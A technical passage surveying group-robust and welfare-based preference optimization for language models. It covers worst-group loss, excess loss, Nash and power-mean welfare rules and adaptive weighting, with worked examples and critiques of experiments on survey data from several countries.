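A group-conditioned policy with unlimited capacity can fit each group separately, so one policy $\pi^\circ$ minimizes every group's loss at once. Any other policy has a loss at least as high for every group, so

$$\max_g\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_g\mathcal{L}_g(\pi^\circ)\qquad\text{for every }\pi$$

The same $\pi^\circ$ minimizes every weighted sum of the losses, including the pooled loss of a policy that sees the group label, so the robust and pooled objectives share an optimum.

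Ramesh and colleagues prove a version of this for reward. They show that if a group-conditioned policy maximizes the lowest penalized reward of any group, the standard closed-form solution is still optimal. They cite this as a reason not to apply the worst-case rule to the reward-maximization step, and apply it to the loss instead. But the argument above also applies to the loss.

The method can still help in a real network, where the groups share limited parameters and the weights affect the tradeoff between their fits. The weights also affect how quickly each group's fit improves, which matters if training stops early or if one group's choices are harder to learn.

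Minimizing the worst group's training loss may help less when that group has little data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that a large classifier can fit its training data perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves the worst-group rule nothing to correct. The classifier may still do badly on new examples from some groups. They got substantially higher worst-group accuracy only after adding stronger regularization or early stopping, with gains of 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. A language model could similarly memorize a small group's comparisons and still do badly on new ones.

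### Worst loss and worst reward

The grieving user example shows how much this method differs from max-min training. If the prompt names the user's group, the system doesn't have to compromise between the replies. But the method doesn't specify what to do when the system can't tell which group a user belongs to, which is the case max-min training addresses.

One could apply the worst-loss rule to a shared policy by leaving out the group label. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's implied reward gap in favour of the spiritual reply, and $P_g$ the share of choices in group $g$ that favour it. The DPO loss simplifies to

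$$\mathcal{L}_g(\Delta)=\log(1+e^{\Delta})-P_g\,\Delta$$

so the first group's loss minus the second's is $-(P_1-P_2)\Delta$. With $P_1=0.88$ and $P_2=0.27$, the second group has the higher loss whenever $\Delta$ is positive, and the first group has it whenever $\Delta$ is negative. A move away from zero in either direction raises the larger loss. The best shared policy therefore has $\Delta=0$, so a reference policy that gives each reply half the time stays as it was.

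The result would be the same for any pair of replies where the majorities of the two groups prefer different replies, regardless of how much either group cares. The max-min and regret rules do depend on how much each group cares, and neither leads to an even mixture here.

### High loss without neglect

Even a policy that predicts a group as well as possible has some loss, because members of a group disagree and individuals are inconsistent. If a share $P$ of a group's choices favour one response, no policy can bring the DPO loss on that pair below

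$$H(P)=-P\log P-(1-P)\log(1-P)$$

This is the entropy of the group's choices, and it is highest for an even split:

| Group | Share choosing its more popular reply | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 50% | 0.693 |
| Prefers the spiritual reply, tired annotators | 69% | 0.619 |
| Prefers the secular reply | 73% | 0.582 |
| Prefers the spiritual reply | 88% | 0.365 |
| Nearly unanimous | 90% | 0.325 |

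Suppose a developer trains on the evenly split group and the nearly unanimous one. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both groups have a loss of 0.693. The evenly split group's loss can't go any lower. The other group's loss begins to fall, and the algorithm moves weight away from that group. Once the nearly unanimous group gets close to its lowest possible loss, the evenly split group gains 100 times the weight of the other in about 25 steps, with a step size of 0.5.

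The objective has a worse problem than the algorithm, because the reference policy already minimises the objective before any training. The largest group loss under that policy is 0.693, and no policy can achieve a lower one. Yet 90% of the second group's choices favour a reply that the reference policy gives no more often than the alternative.

If the even split reflects indifference, nobody is losing out. If it reflects strong opposing preferences, the members might have a real complaint, but giving the whole group more weight would not help. The developer would have to divide the group to address it.

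The other rows of the table show the same confusion in milder forms. The group that prefers the secular reply has a higher minimum loss than the group that prefers the spiritual one only because its preference is weaker. If the annotators in the spiritual group are tired, as in the earlier example, that group becomes the worse-fitted of the two even though its members still want the same thing.

The squared loss also has this problem. Its minimum for a pair is $P(1-P)/\beta^2$, so with $\beta=0.01$ the lowest possible loss is 2,500 for the evenly split group and 900 for the nearly unanimous group.

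### Subtracting the unavoidable loss

A natural remedy is to subtract each group's lowest achievable loss $\mathcal{L}_g^\star$ and minimize the largest excess:

$$\min_\pi\max_g\big(\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)-\mathcal{L}_g^\star\big)$$

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposed this for machine learning in general and called the excess "regret". *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) uses "excess risk" instead, to avoid confusion with another meaning of "regret". "Excess loss" is clearer here too, because a group's regret already means a shortfall in reward.

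Agarwal and Zhang construct an example with two models to choose from and two data sources, one noisy and one noise-free. Choosing the model with the smaller worst-case loss gives a worst-case excess loss of 0.21, while choosing the one with the smaller worst-case excess loss gives 0.03. They point out that the model chosen the second way need not be better on every source.

Before training, the excess is 0 for the evenly split group above and 0.368 for the nearly unanimous one, so weight now goes to the group that can improve. A fully flexible model minimizes the largest excess only when it fits every group as well as possible, but it can minimize the largest raw loss while better-predicted groups still have room to improve.

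Nobody knows $\mathcal{L}_g^\star$ in advance. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, estimate it for groups of patients who had different medical tests. For each group, they train models on some of the patients and measure the loss on the rest. They choose the type of model by a second round of cross-validation within the training data, because choosing and evaluating on the same patients would make the estimate too low. They then subtract a margin for sampling error, which is larger for smaller groups, because an estimate that is too high would hide some of a group's excess loss and give the group too little weight.

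The complete method cut worst-group loss by up to 79% and excess loss by up to 95% relative to earlier methods. Some of that improvement may come from other parts of the method, which help groups learn from one another. The equivalent for preference data would be to train a separate policy for each group first. This would use up much of the computation that group-robust preference optimization saves by not learning group rewards, and the estimates would be least reliable for the smallest groups.

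Excess loss still doesn't measure reward. In the grieving user example, a shared policy that minimizes the largest excess has an implied reward gap of 0.35 in favour of the spiritual reply. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy under which both replies are equally likely, it gives that reply 97% of the time. The policy is a good compromise for predicting the two groups' choices, but it balances their rewards poorly because the group that prefers the secular reply almost never gets it.

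### Tests on simulated groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on a small artificial problem with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons. They ran it with 20 random seeds and compared it with ordinary DPO and IPO, and with versions that simply give each group equal total weight. They varied two things:

- **Size.** One group supplied 20% of the comparisons and the other 80%.
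- **Difficulty.** In one group, each comparison paired a response with the one furthest from it, which makes the better response easy to learn. In the other group, it paired neighbouring responses.

When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, the robust versions had a clearly lower worst-group loss than either alternative. They also had a lower reward error, which measures how much true reward a group loses when the model picks its answer. When only size differed, equal weighting did almost as well, because a fixed correction is enough for a difference in size, though it doesn't address a difference in difficulty.

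The main version of this test provides little evidence about conflicting preferences because, according to the paper's formulas, both groups have the same reward function. The model has trouble fitting both groups only because it receives their features in different orders and has to use one set of parameters for both. The groups therefore compete for limited capacity, which is the situation where the method should help, but they would prefer the same answers.

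In another version, the groups have the same features but different rewards. The robust DPO method had the lowest worst-group reward error when difficulty varied. The robust IPO method overfitted, with a lower worst-group loss than plain IPO but a higher reward error. Reducing the worst-group loss can therefore still leave the worst-off group with worse answers.

### Survey answers from five countries

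The test with a language model used GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions and the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. Ramesh and colleagues took the answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named the country and listed the options, and the model had to reply with an option's letter.

For every question and country, they made the most popular option the winning response and picked another option at random as the losing one. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, to produce the most popular answers, and used the result as the reference policy. They then trained it further with either IPO or its group-robust version, including the country in the prompt in both cases, and averaged the results over five seeds.

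The robust version gave the worst-fitted country a lower test loss and a higher accuracy, which is the share of pairs ordered correctly. It also narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-fitted countries. The paper reports these results only in plots. Judging by the plots' scales, the worst-fitted country's accuracy was around 70–75% under both methods, so the gain was probably about five percentage points or less. Its loss was roughly 1,600 to 2,000. Every country's loss starts at 2,500, because training starts from the reference policy, whose log-ratio is zero, and $\beta$ was 0.01.

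The worst-fitted groups were the second and fifth, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries. Neither is short of data, and Japan has the most. The reference policy already ordered pairs from these two countries less accurately than pairs from the others, so Ramesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the base model. The robust method increased both countries' influence, whereas equal weighting would have reduced it.

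The evidence for a benefit is modest. The test set is a tenth of the data, with only about 57 questions for Egypt and 71 for Japan, so each accuracy has a standard error of 5 to 6 points. Averaging over seeds reduces noise from training, but it reduces noise from the small test set only if the test questions also change between seeds. After separate tuning, the robust method also used twice the learning rate of plain IPO and lowered it according to the worst country's validation loss instead of the average. These settings could explain some of the difference between the methods.

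Ramesh and colleagues want the model to match each country's distribution of answers, but the training pairs record only which option was most popular. A question that divides a country 51 to 49 produces the same pairs as one that divides it 95 to 5. A model that learned these pairs perfectly would report the most common view as the opinion of the whole country.

The task is to predict what people in a country think, so a high loss for Japan means that the model predicts Japanese opinion less accurately. The model may well also give Japanese users worse answers, but the experiment didn't test whether people like its answers.

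### Stated limits and later work

Ramesh and colleagues say that their method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. They also acknowledge that it assumes known groups, and that focusing on the worst group often makes the average or the best group worse. To soften this, they propose a trade-off parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)+\chi\,\max_g\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)$$

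The developer fixes the base weights $\mu_g$, and each group's weight can't fall below $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. With five equal base weights and $\chi=0.5$, every group keeps at least 10% of the weight, and none can have more than 60%. This minimum would also limit the damage from an evenly split group, since the model would still learn from the other groups' data. In the simulations, raising $\chi$ from 0 to 1 steadily lowered the worst group's loss and raised the average loss. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$.

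Later papers have mostly applied the method to groups other than groups of people. Ramesh and colleagues had suggested this, giving subjects such as mathematics and physics as possible groups. *FairPO* (2025) applies the worst-group rule to sets of labels in a classification task, and *TPO* (2026) builds on the same rule to make DPO perform better on data unlike its training set.

Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the method with three others on questions about European financial regulation in *FinRegQA-EU*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 359 pairs and tested it on 100 questions. The group-robust version raised the average score from AI judges by 0.088 on a five-point scale, the smallest gain of the four, while plain DPO raised it by 0.113. Both scored 0.229 on a separate measure of citation accuracy, below the untrained model's 0.245. This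 is only weak evidence against the method, because AI judges supplied all the preferences and an average score can't show whether the worst group did better. None of these papers repeats the five-country experiment.

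## Rules between the average and the worst case

Max-min training and group-robust preference optimization both focus on one group at a time. A developer can instead give worse-off groups extra weight while still counting the others. Several rules do this by combining the groups' average rewards $v_g$ under a policy into a single score.

### Four rules and one example

In the example that illustrated the egalitarian principle, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Here the two halves are the groups.

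The weighted average, $\sum_g w_g v_g$, gives both responses a score of 2 if the groups have equal weights. If the group that gets 3 has 60% of the weight, the unequal response scores higher, 2.2 to 2. The rule ignores inequality, so a developer can protect a group only by raising its weight.

Nash welfare multiplies the rewards instead: $\prod_g v_g^{w_g}$. With equal weights, the equal response scores 2 and the unequal one $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$. A 10% gain then counts the same for every group, so an extra 0.1 for a group at 1 is worth about as much as an extra 0.3 for a group at 3. (Apart from the name, the rule has little to do with Nash learning from human feedback.)

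Leximin compares options by their worst-off groups, then by their second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. It also selects the equal response, by 2 to 1. It differs from max-min only when there is a tie. For example, suppose a third group is already better off than the other two and is the only one that asks about cooking. Better cooking answers don't raise the minimum, so max-min training with a KL penalty leaves the cooking answers unchanged, while leximin would count the improvement.

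### Zero points and scales

Preference comparisons determine neither the zero point nor the scale of a group's reward. The weighted average needs a common scale but no zero point. Nash welfare needs a zero point but no common scale, because doubling one group's rewards multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. In the grieving user example, the product of the two groups' rewards is $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$. If the first group's annotators are tired and their fitted gap falls from 2 to 0.8, the best $p$ is still 1/2, whereas an equally weighted average would switch to the secular reply. Leximin and max-min need both a common zero and a common scale, since they compare one group's level with another's.

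Nash welfare also requires positive rewards, but the rewards implied by DPO are negative for every response that training has made less likely. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) add the same constant $C$ to all rewards to make them positive, and they acknowledge that the choice of constant can change which policy is best. In the example, the product becomes $(2p+C)(1-p+C)$, and the best $p$ is $(2+C)/4$, up to a maximum of 1. With $C=1$ the policy gives the spiritual reply 75% of the time, and with $C=2$ it always does, as if the developer had maximized the average. A large constant generally has this effect because it shrinks the proportional differences between groups.

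Park and colleagues mention a version called Nash bargaining, which subtracts each group's lowest reward before multiplying. This removes the undetermined constants but makes the result depend on the worst response available. Adding the sermon from the earlier example, with a reward of 3 for the first group and −10 for the second, changes the best policy from an even mixture to always giving the spiritual reply, even though the policy never gives the sermon.

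### A parameter from average to minimum

A single formula contains the average, Nash welfare and the minimum:

$$W_\rho(v)=\Big(\sum_g w_g\,v_g^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

The weighted power mean with exponent $\rho$ equals the weighted average at $\rho=1$. It approaches Nash welfare as $\rho$ goes to 0 and the minimum as $\rho$ goes to $-\infty$. Zhong and colleagues use it with equal weights. The trade-off parameter $\chi$ in group-robust preference optimization plays a similar role for training losses.

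In the grieving user example without a KL penalty, the best policy for $\rho<1$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\Big(\frac{2^{\rho}\,w}{1-w}\Big)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

where $w$ is the weight of the group that prefers the spiritual reply. The table shows how often that policy gives the spiritual reply.

| $\rho$ | Equal weights | 99% of the weight on the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 100% | 100% |
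| 0.5 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 50% | 99% |
| −1 | 41% | 88% |
| −5 | 36% | 55% |
| $-\infty$ (minimum) | 33% | 33% |

Nash welfare gives each group its favourite reply in proportion to its weight. This result is attractive to anyone who thinks 1% of users should have some influence but not a veto, though it depends on both groups' zero points being set correctly. As $\rho$ falls, the weights matter less.

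Park and colleagues use a different family, which also works with negative rewards:

$$A_\alpha(r)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g}e^{\alpha r_g}\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups. The formula approaches the average as $\alpha$ goes to 0, the minimum as it goes to $-\infty$, and the maximum as it goes to $+\infty$. With $\alpha=-1$, the equal response scores 2 and the unequal one 1.57. Adding the same constant to everybody's rewards doesn't change the ranking, but adding different constants to different groups can, as the theorem about weighted sums implies. Scale also matters, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the ranking as doubling $\alpha$.

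Park and colleagues list six axioms for the family, including the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one should not lower the score. The principle can hold only when $\alpha\le0$. With $\alpha=1$, the unequal response scores 2.43, which is higher than the equal one.

The two papers also apply their rules at different points. Zhong and colleagues average each group's reward over everything the policy does before applying their rule, while Park and colleagues combine the groups' rewards for each response and then maximize the result. Mixing responses has no benefit under Park and colleagues' method because it scores each response separately. In the grieving user example, the spiritual reply has the higher combined score for every finite negative $\alpha$, so without a penalty the policy always gives it, however strongly the developer wanted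 to protect the worst-off group.

### How much data the rules need

Zhong and colleagues assume that each group's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the groups' weights all lie in a shared space of only $m$ dimensions. They fit all the rewards together and work out which rewards are still plausible given the data. They then choose the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible rewards. With $n$ comparisons from each of $K$ groups, its welfare falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

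$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(m^2+\frac{d\,m^2\log d}{K}+\log\frac{K}{\delta}\Big)}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. The factor $C^*$ is large when the comparisons say little about the responses that the best policy would give. "Best" means the best policy that gives one fixed response to each prompt, so the theorem doesn't cover mixtures.

Halving the error bound takes four times as many comparisons whether the rule is average welfare, Nash welfare or the minimum. If the groups supply different numbers of comparisons, $n$ is the number from the smallest group. Park and colleagues prove a similar bound for their family of rules, with a constant that depends on $\alpha$. Fairer rules therefore don't change the rate, but the constants may differ a good deal. Nash welfare, for instance, is very sensitive to errors about a group whose reward is close to zero.

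The middle term shows the benefit of learning from all groups together. Fitting each group alone would put roughly $d$ inside the brackets, so, ignoring constants, sharing improves the bound only when $K$ exceeds $m^2\log d$. With 1,000 features and three shared dimensions, the threshold is about 60 groups, far more than the few countries in most experiments. But the bound may be too pessimistic. In a simulation with 24 groups, 24 features and three shared dimensions, the joint method beat separate fits at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per group. Pooled reward models did much worse even when each group had equal total weight, so correcting for group size did not make up for losing the group labels. Zhong and colleagues trained only for Nash welfare in this simulation, so it doesn't compare the rules.

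These theorems also assume that people report their preferences honestly. Park and colleagues give an example in which annotators state probabilities instead of choosing, and the developer takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. One person thinks the first answer is better with probability 0.6, and everyone else says 0.2. Honest reports give the first answer a probability of 1/3. By claiming 0.87 instead, that person raises it to about 0.6, which matches their own view, no matter how many others there are. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect of their reports on everyone else, which makes honesty the best strategy. They admit that developers rarely impose such charges today.

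A 2026 successor, *Who Should We Listen to More?*, uses the power family to decide whose labels to collect. Its welfare function measures how accurately the training labels represent each person, not how much reward a policy gives. The paper proves that maximizing average accuracy can leave one group with arbitrarily poor labels even when the budget could meet every group's minimum requirement. Suitable group weights can fix this, but if one allocation is uniquely best for the worst-represented person, a sufficiently negative $\rho$ selects it regardless of the weights. A developer who wants to favour a particular group therefore can't set $\rho$ too low.

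### Adaptive weights

A developer can also adjust the weights during training. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried this in a federated system, where each group keeps its own data and returns only scores to a central server. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, developed the method further. Each step of APPA works as follows:

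1. The server samples answers from the current policy and sends them to every group.
2. Each group scores the answers from 0 to 1.
3. The server combines the groups' scores for each answer into one reward and updates the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization.
4. The server updates a running record of how well each group has done, $h_g \leftarrow 0.8\,h_g+0.2\,\bar r_g$, where $\bar r_g$ is the group's average score in this step.

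The record determines the weights for the next step:

$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{j}e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}}$$

A group whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. The server then uses $\log\big(\frac1K\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$ as the reward. This resembles the formula from Park and colleagues, but the exponents here are positive and, with many groups, close to zero, so the result is nearly proportional to the weighted average $\sum_g\alpha_g r_g$. The protection for worse-off groups comes from the changing weights.

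The server returns to a plain average when the groups' scores are nearly equal. To measure this, it computes a fairness index, the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{1+(\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2}$$

with the standard deviation and mean taken across groups. Rewards of 2 and 2 give an index of 1, while 3 and 1 give 0.8. The index measures equality and not quality, so an answer that everyone finds equally bad also gets 1.

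### Comparing the rules on the same groups

The December 2025 evaluation trained Gemma-2-2B on GlobalOpinionQA, the survey data from the five-country test, but with each available country as its own group. One task was to predict the distribution of a typical group's answers, and the other was to rank the options by popularity. Each group's score measured how close the model came to that country's answers, as estimated by a separate prediction model. This gives all groups the same zero and scale, assuming that equal accuracy means equal satisfaction.

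The rules hardly differed on distributions. The reward was based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Average, minimum and adaptive training all ended with an average distance of 0.05 and a fairness index of 0.98 or 0.99. The adaptive rule probably never took effect, because it switched to plain averaging when the index reached 0.9, and the index was already 0.98 before this training began. Srewa and colleagues nevertheless recommend adaptive weighting with this reward. They also define the reward as a distance, with 0 as a perfect match, so the minimum rule, taken literally, would have trained on the best-served country.

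The ranking task gave the adaptive rule more to do. One reward, which the paper calls Borda, gives credit for each option in its correct position, with more credit near the top. (It is not the Borda score of a response.)

| Training | Fairness index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

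Adaptive weighting had the best average score, but average training had the best score for the worst-off country. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the best worst-group score and attributes it to adaptive weighting, but that number is the method's average. But with a reward based on rank correlation, adaptive weighting scored highest for the worst-off country, with 0.47 against 0.43 for minimum training and 0.40 for average training.

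For APPA, Srewa and colleagues raised the threshold for plain averaging to 0.99 and tested three small models. They used the country data again and added OpinionQA, a collection of US survey answers grouped by traits such as religion, income and party. Each cell below gives the average score, then the lowest group's score. "Start" is the model after ordinary fine-tuning on the most common answers.

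| Task | Model | Start | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, distribution | Gemma-2-2B | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Countries, distribution | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Countries, distribution | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking | Gemma-2-2B | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
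| Countries, ranking | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, ranking | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, distribution | Gemma-2-2B | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US groups, distribution | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
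| US groups, ranking | Gemma-2-2B | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, ranking | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA has the highest average in ten of these eleven rows and the highest worst-group score of the three rules in nine. The exception for the average is Qwen on distributions for US groups, where minimum training averaged 0.823 and APPA 0.780.

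Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst group's score by up to 28% over average training. The 28% is for Gemma's country rankings, where the worst group scores 0.359 with average training and 0.461 with APPA. But Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst-off country before any fine-tuning, so APPA's gain over the original model is 6%. On the US rankings, none of the three rules raised the lowest score for Gemma or Qwen above its starting value.

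Training on the minimum doesn't produce the highest minimum in the table, partly because the two minimums are calculated differently. The server takes the lowest score separately for each answer, whereas the table shows the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. Max-min training as Chakraborty and colleagues define it compares group averages, so these results don't directly test their method.

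The fairness index favours APPA and minimum training much more clearly. On country distributions, both reach at least 0.999, while average training stays near 0.97. But for Gemma, average training scores exactly 0.0300 below minimum training on all three similarity measures, and the gap for Llama is almost identical. Differences caused by training would rarely be so regular, and average and minimum training have nearly the same alignment scores for these models, so the alignment scores are safer evidence. However, the alignment scores have no error bars, and the same prediction model supplied both the training rewards and the test targets.

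### Mixing policies after training

All these methods require retraining the policy if the developer changes the rule or the weights. Wang and colleagues avoid this by training one policy per group and combining the finished policies. As described above, the best shared policy for a weighted average of rewards is proportional to $\prod_g\pi_g^*(y\mid x)^{\lambda_g}$. Once the developer has chosen the weights, combining the policies requires no more training.

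For the max-min version, measured against each group's own best policy, the weights are those that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\sum_y\prod_g\pi_g^*(y\mid x)^{\lambda_g}\Big]$$

The algorithm starts with equal weights. At each step it draws a prompt and samples several responses from the reference policy. It uses the probabilities that the trained policies assign to these responses to estimate how the expression changes with each weight. It then multiplies the weights by exponential factors that lower the expression, and rescales them. The final weights are the averages over all steps. In the grieving user example with $\beta=0.1$ and an even-handed reference policy, they are about 0.36 for the first group and 0.64 for the second.

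Wang and colleagues first tested this on film reviews with Llama 3.2-3B. One policy learned to write positive reviews, and the other learned to write short ones. The weight on positivity settled at 0.386, and the combined policy scored better on the max-min objective than mixtures with six other weights. A single pooled model learned to write short reviews but largely failed to produce positive ones.

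In the test of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour described earlier, the mixture's lowest win rate was 46.3% with a weak KL penalty and 53.1% with a strong one. These were 1.7 and 7 points higher than the lowest win rates from max-min training. The mixture beat the reference model on all three qualities only with the strong penalty. With the weak penalty, the humorous policy's weight fell almost to zero because the harmless policy already scored well on humour.

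The "groups" in both tests were criteria, so the results don't show how well the method reconciles people who disagree. The method reduces training, but the developer has to keep every policy in memory and find the weights again when adding a group.

### Choosing among sampled responses

The easiest method to set up does not change the policy. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) samples several responses to a prompt, scores each one with every reward model, and returns the response whose lowest score is highest. Its reward models also represent criteria, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness, for users whose priorities the developer doesn't know. The paper uses the method to demonstrate the properties of the worst-score objective and calls for more practical algorithms.

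If it used group rewards instead of criteria, the method could find a compromise that the policy rarely produces. Suppose 5% of the model's replies to the grieving user mention both faith and time, and these are worth 0.8 to each group. At least one such reply appears in 56% of sets of 16 samples and 96% of sets of 64. If the policy never produces a compromise, every reply leaves one group with 0 and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. The developer also pays for the extra samples on every request, and still needs group rewards with a common zero and scale.

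## When the objectives choose different policies

Suppose 100 annotators from three countries each compare the same two responses, A and B, once:

| Country | Annotators | Number choosing A | Share choosing A | Reward gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 36 | 90% | 2.197 |
| Second | 30 | 12 | 40% | −0.405 |
| Third | 30 | 12 | 40% | −0.405 |

The reward gap is $\log\big(P_g/(1-P_g)\big)$, the value that a Bradley–Terry fit to that country's comparisons alone would give. We first assume no penalty for leaving the reference policy. A shared policy is then just the probability $p$ of giving A.

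Annotators chose A in 60 of the 100 pooled comparisons. Pooled training fits a reward gap of 0.405 in favor of A, and the resulting policy always gives A, although most annotators in two of the three countries prefer B.

Average welfare also favours A, because the first country's preference is strong enough to outweigh the other two. With equal weights, the average gap is $(2.197-0.405-0.405)/3=0.462$, and weighting countries by size raises it to 0.636.

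The max-min policy depends on where the developer sets the zero point of each country's rewards. If B's reward is zero in every country, the average rewards are $2.197p$ in the first country and $-0.405p$ in the others. The lowest average is highest at $p=0$, so the policy always gives B. If the developer makes each country's rewards sum to zero, the averages become $1.099(2p-1)$ and $-0.203(2p-1)$. One of these is negative unless $p=1/2$, so the policy gives each response half the time.

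Both conventions have a history in economics. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models of people's decisions often give the status quo a reward of zero. It treats this and centring as special cases of one rule, which picks an anchor policy and fixes each reward function's average under it. If the anchor policy gives A with probability $m$ and its average reward is set to zero, a policy that gives A with probability $p$ has an average reward of $(p-m)\Delta_g$ for a country with reward gap $\Delta_g$. As with the reference-policy baseline above, any move away from $m$ hurts one side when countries disagree, so max-min training returns the anchor policy regardless of the countries' sizes or the strength of their preferences.

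Minimizing the largest regret gives a different mixture. If the policy gives A with probability $p$, the first country's regret is $2.197(1-p)$ and the others' is $0.405p$. These are equal at $p=0.844$, where every country's regret is 0.34.

### The same people in different groups

Now suppose the developer groups the same annotators by age. Half of each country's annotators are young and half are old, and within each country the two halves choose alike. Each age group then has 50 members, of whom $18+6+6=30$ choose A. Both groups have a reward gap of 0.405, and the rules no longer disagree:

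| Rule | Share of A, grouped by country | Share of A, grouped by age |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 100% | 100% |
| Average welfare, equal or size weights | 100% | 100% |
| Max-min, B set to zero | 0% | 100% |
| Max-min, rewards centred | 50% | 100% |
| Nash bargaining, equal weights | 33% | 100% |
| Min-max regret | 84% | 100% |

(For the countries, Nash bargaining maximizes $p(1-p)^2$.)

The same 40 people still prefer B, but they are a minority in both age groups. Each group's reward is therefore higher for A than for B, and each group's regret is zero when the policy always gives A. With these groups, max-min training produces the same policy as pooling.

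The loss-based method is just as sensitive to the grouping. For a shared policy, minimizing the largest loss among countries leaves the reference policy unchanged, as it does whenever the majorities of two groups disagree. Minimizing the largest loss among age groups instead gives an implied reward gap of 0.405 in favour of A.

### A small group with a strong preference

Pooling and average welfare agreed in that example, but they can disagree when a small group has a strong preference. Suppose a group with 15% of the annotators chooses A 95% of the time, while the other 85% of annotators choose it 40% of the time. Then A wins

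$$0.15\times0.95+0.85\times0.40=48.25\%$$

of comparisons, and pooled training picks B. The average reward gap, weighted by group size, is

$$0.15\times2.944-0.85\times0.405=0.097$$

so average welfare favours A.

Both calculations use the same weights, so group size alone can't explain the difference. Pooling adds up how far each group's choices are from an even split, which is 45 percentage points for the minority and 10 for the majority, a ratio of 4.5. Average welfare adds up reward gaps, and the minority's gap is 7.3 times the majority's. A therefore wins under average welfare once the minority exceeds 12% of annotators, but under pooling it wins only above 18%.

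The pooled result can also be written as a weighted sum of reward gaps:

$$P-\tfrac12=\sum_g w_g\,s_g\,\Delta_g,\qquad s_g=\frac{P_g-\tfrac12}{\Delta_g}$$

Here $s_g$ is the average slope of the logistic curve between zero and the group's reward gap. This slope is 0.153 for the minority and 0.247 for the majority, so pooling gives each unit of the minority's reward gap 62% of the weight it gives a unit of the majority's.

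Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*The Sign Estimator*, 2025) prove a version of this for many responses. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled reward then points in the direction of an average of people's preferences, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices, $P(1-P)$. People who choose almost at random have high variance, so they count for more than people who are nearly certain.

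Under pooling, a person's influence levels off instead of vanishing as their preferences become stronger. Their weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of those preferences, but it also multiplies them, so the two effects offset each other. Similarly, a completely certain annotator still casts one full vote on a single pair. Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that pooling ignores the most certain people in the limit is therefore too strong.

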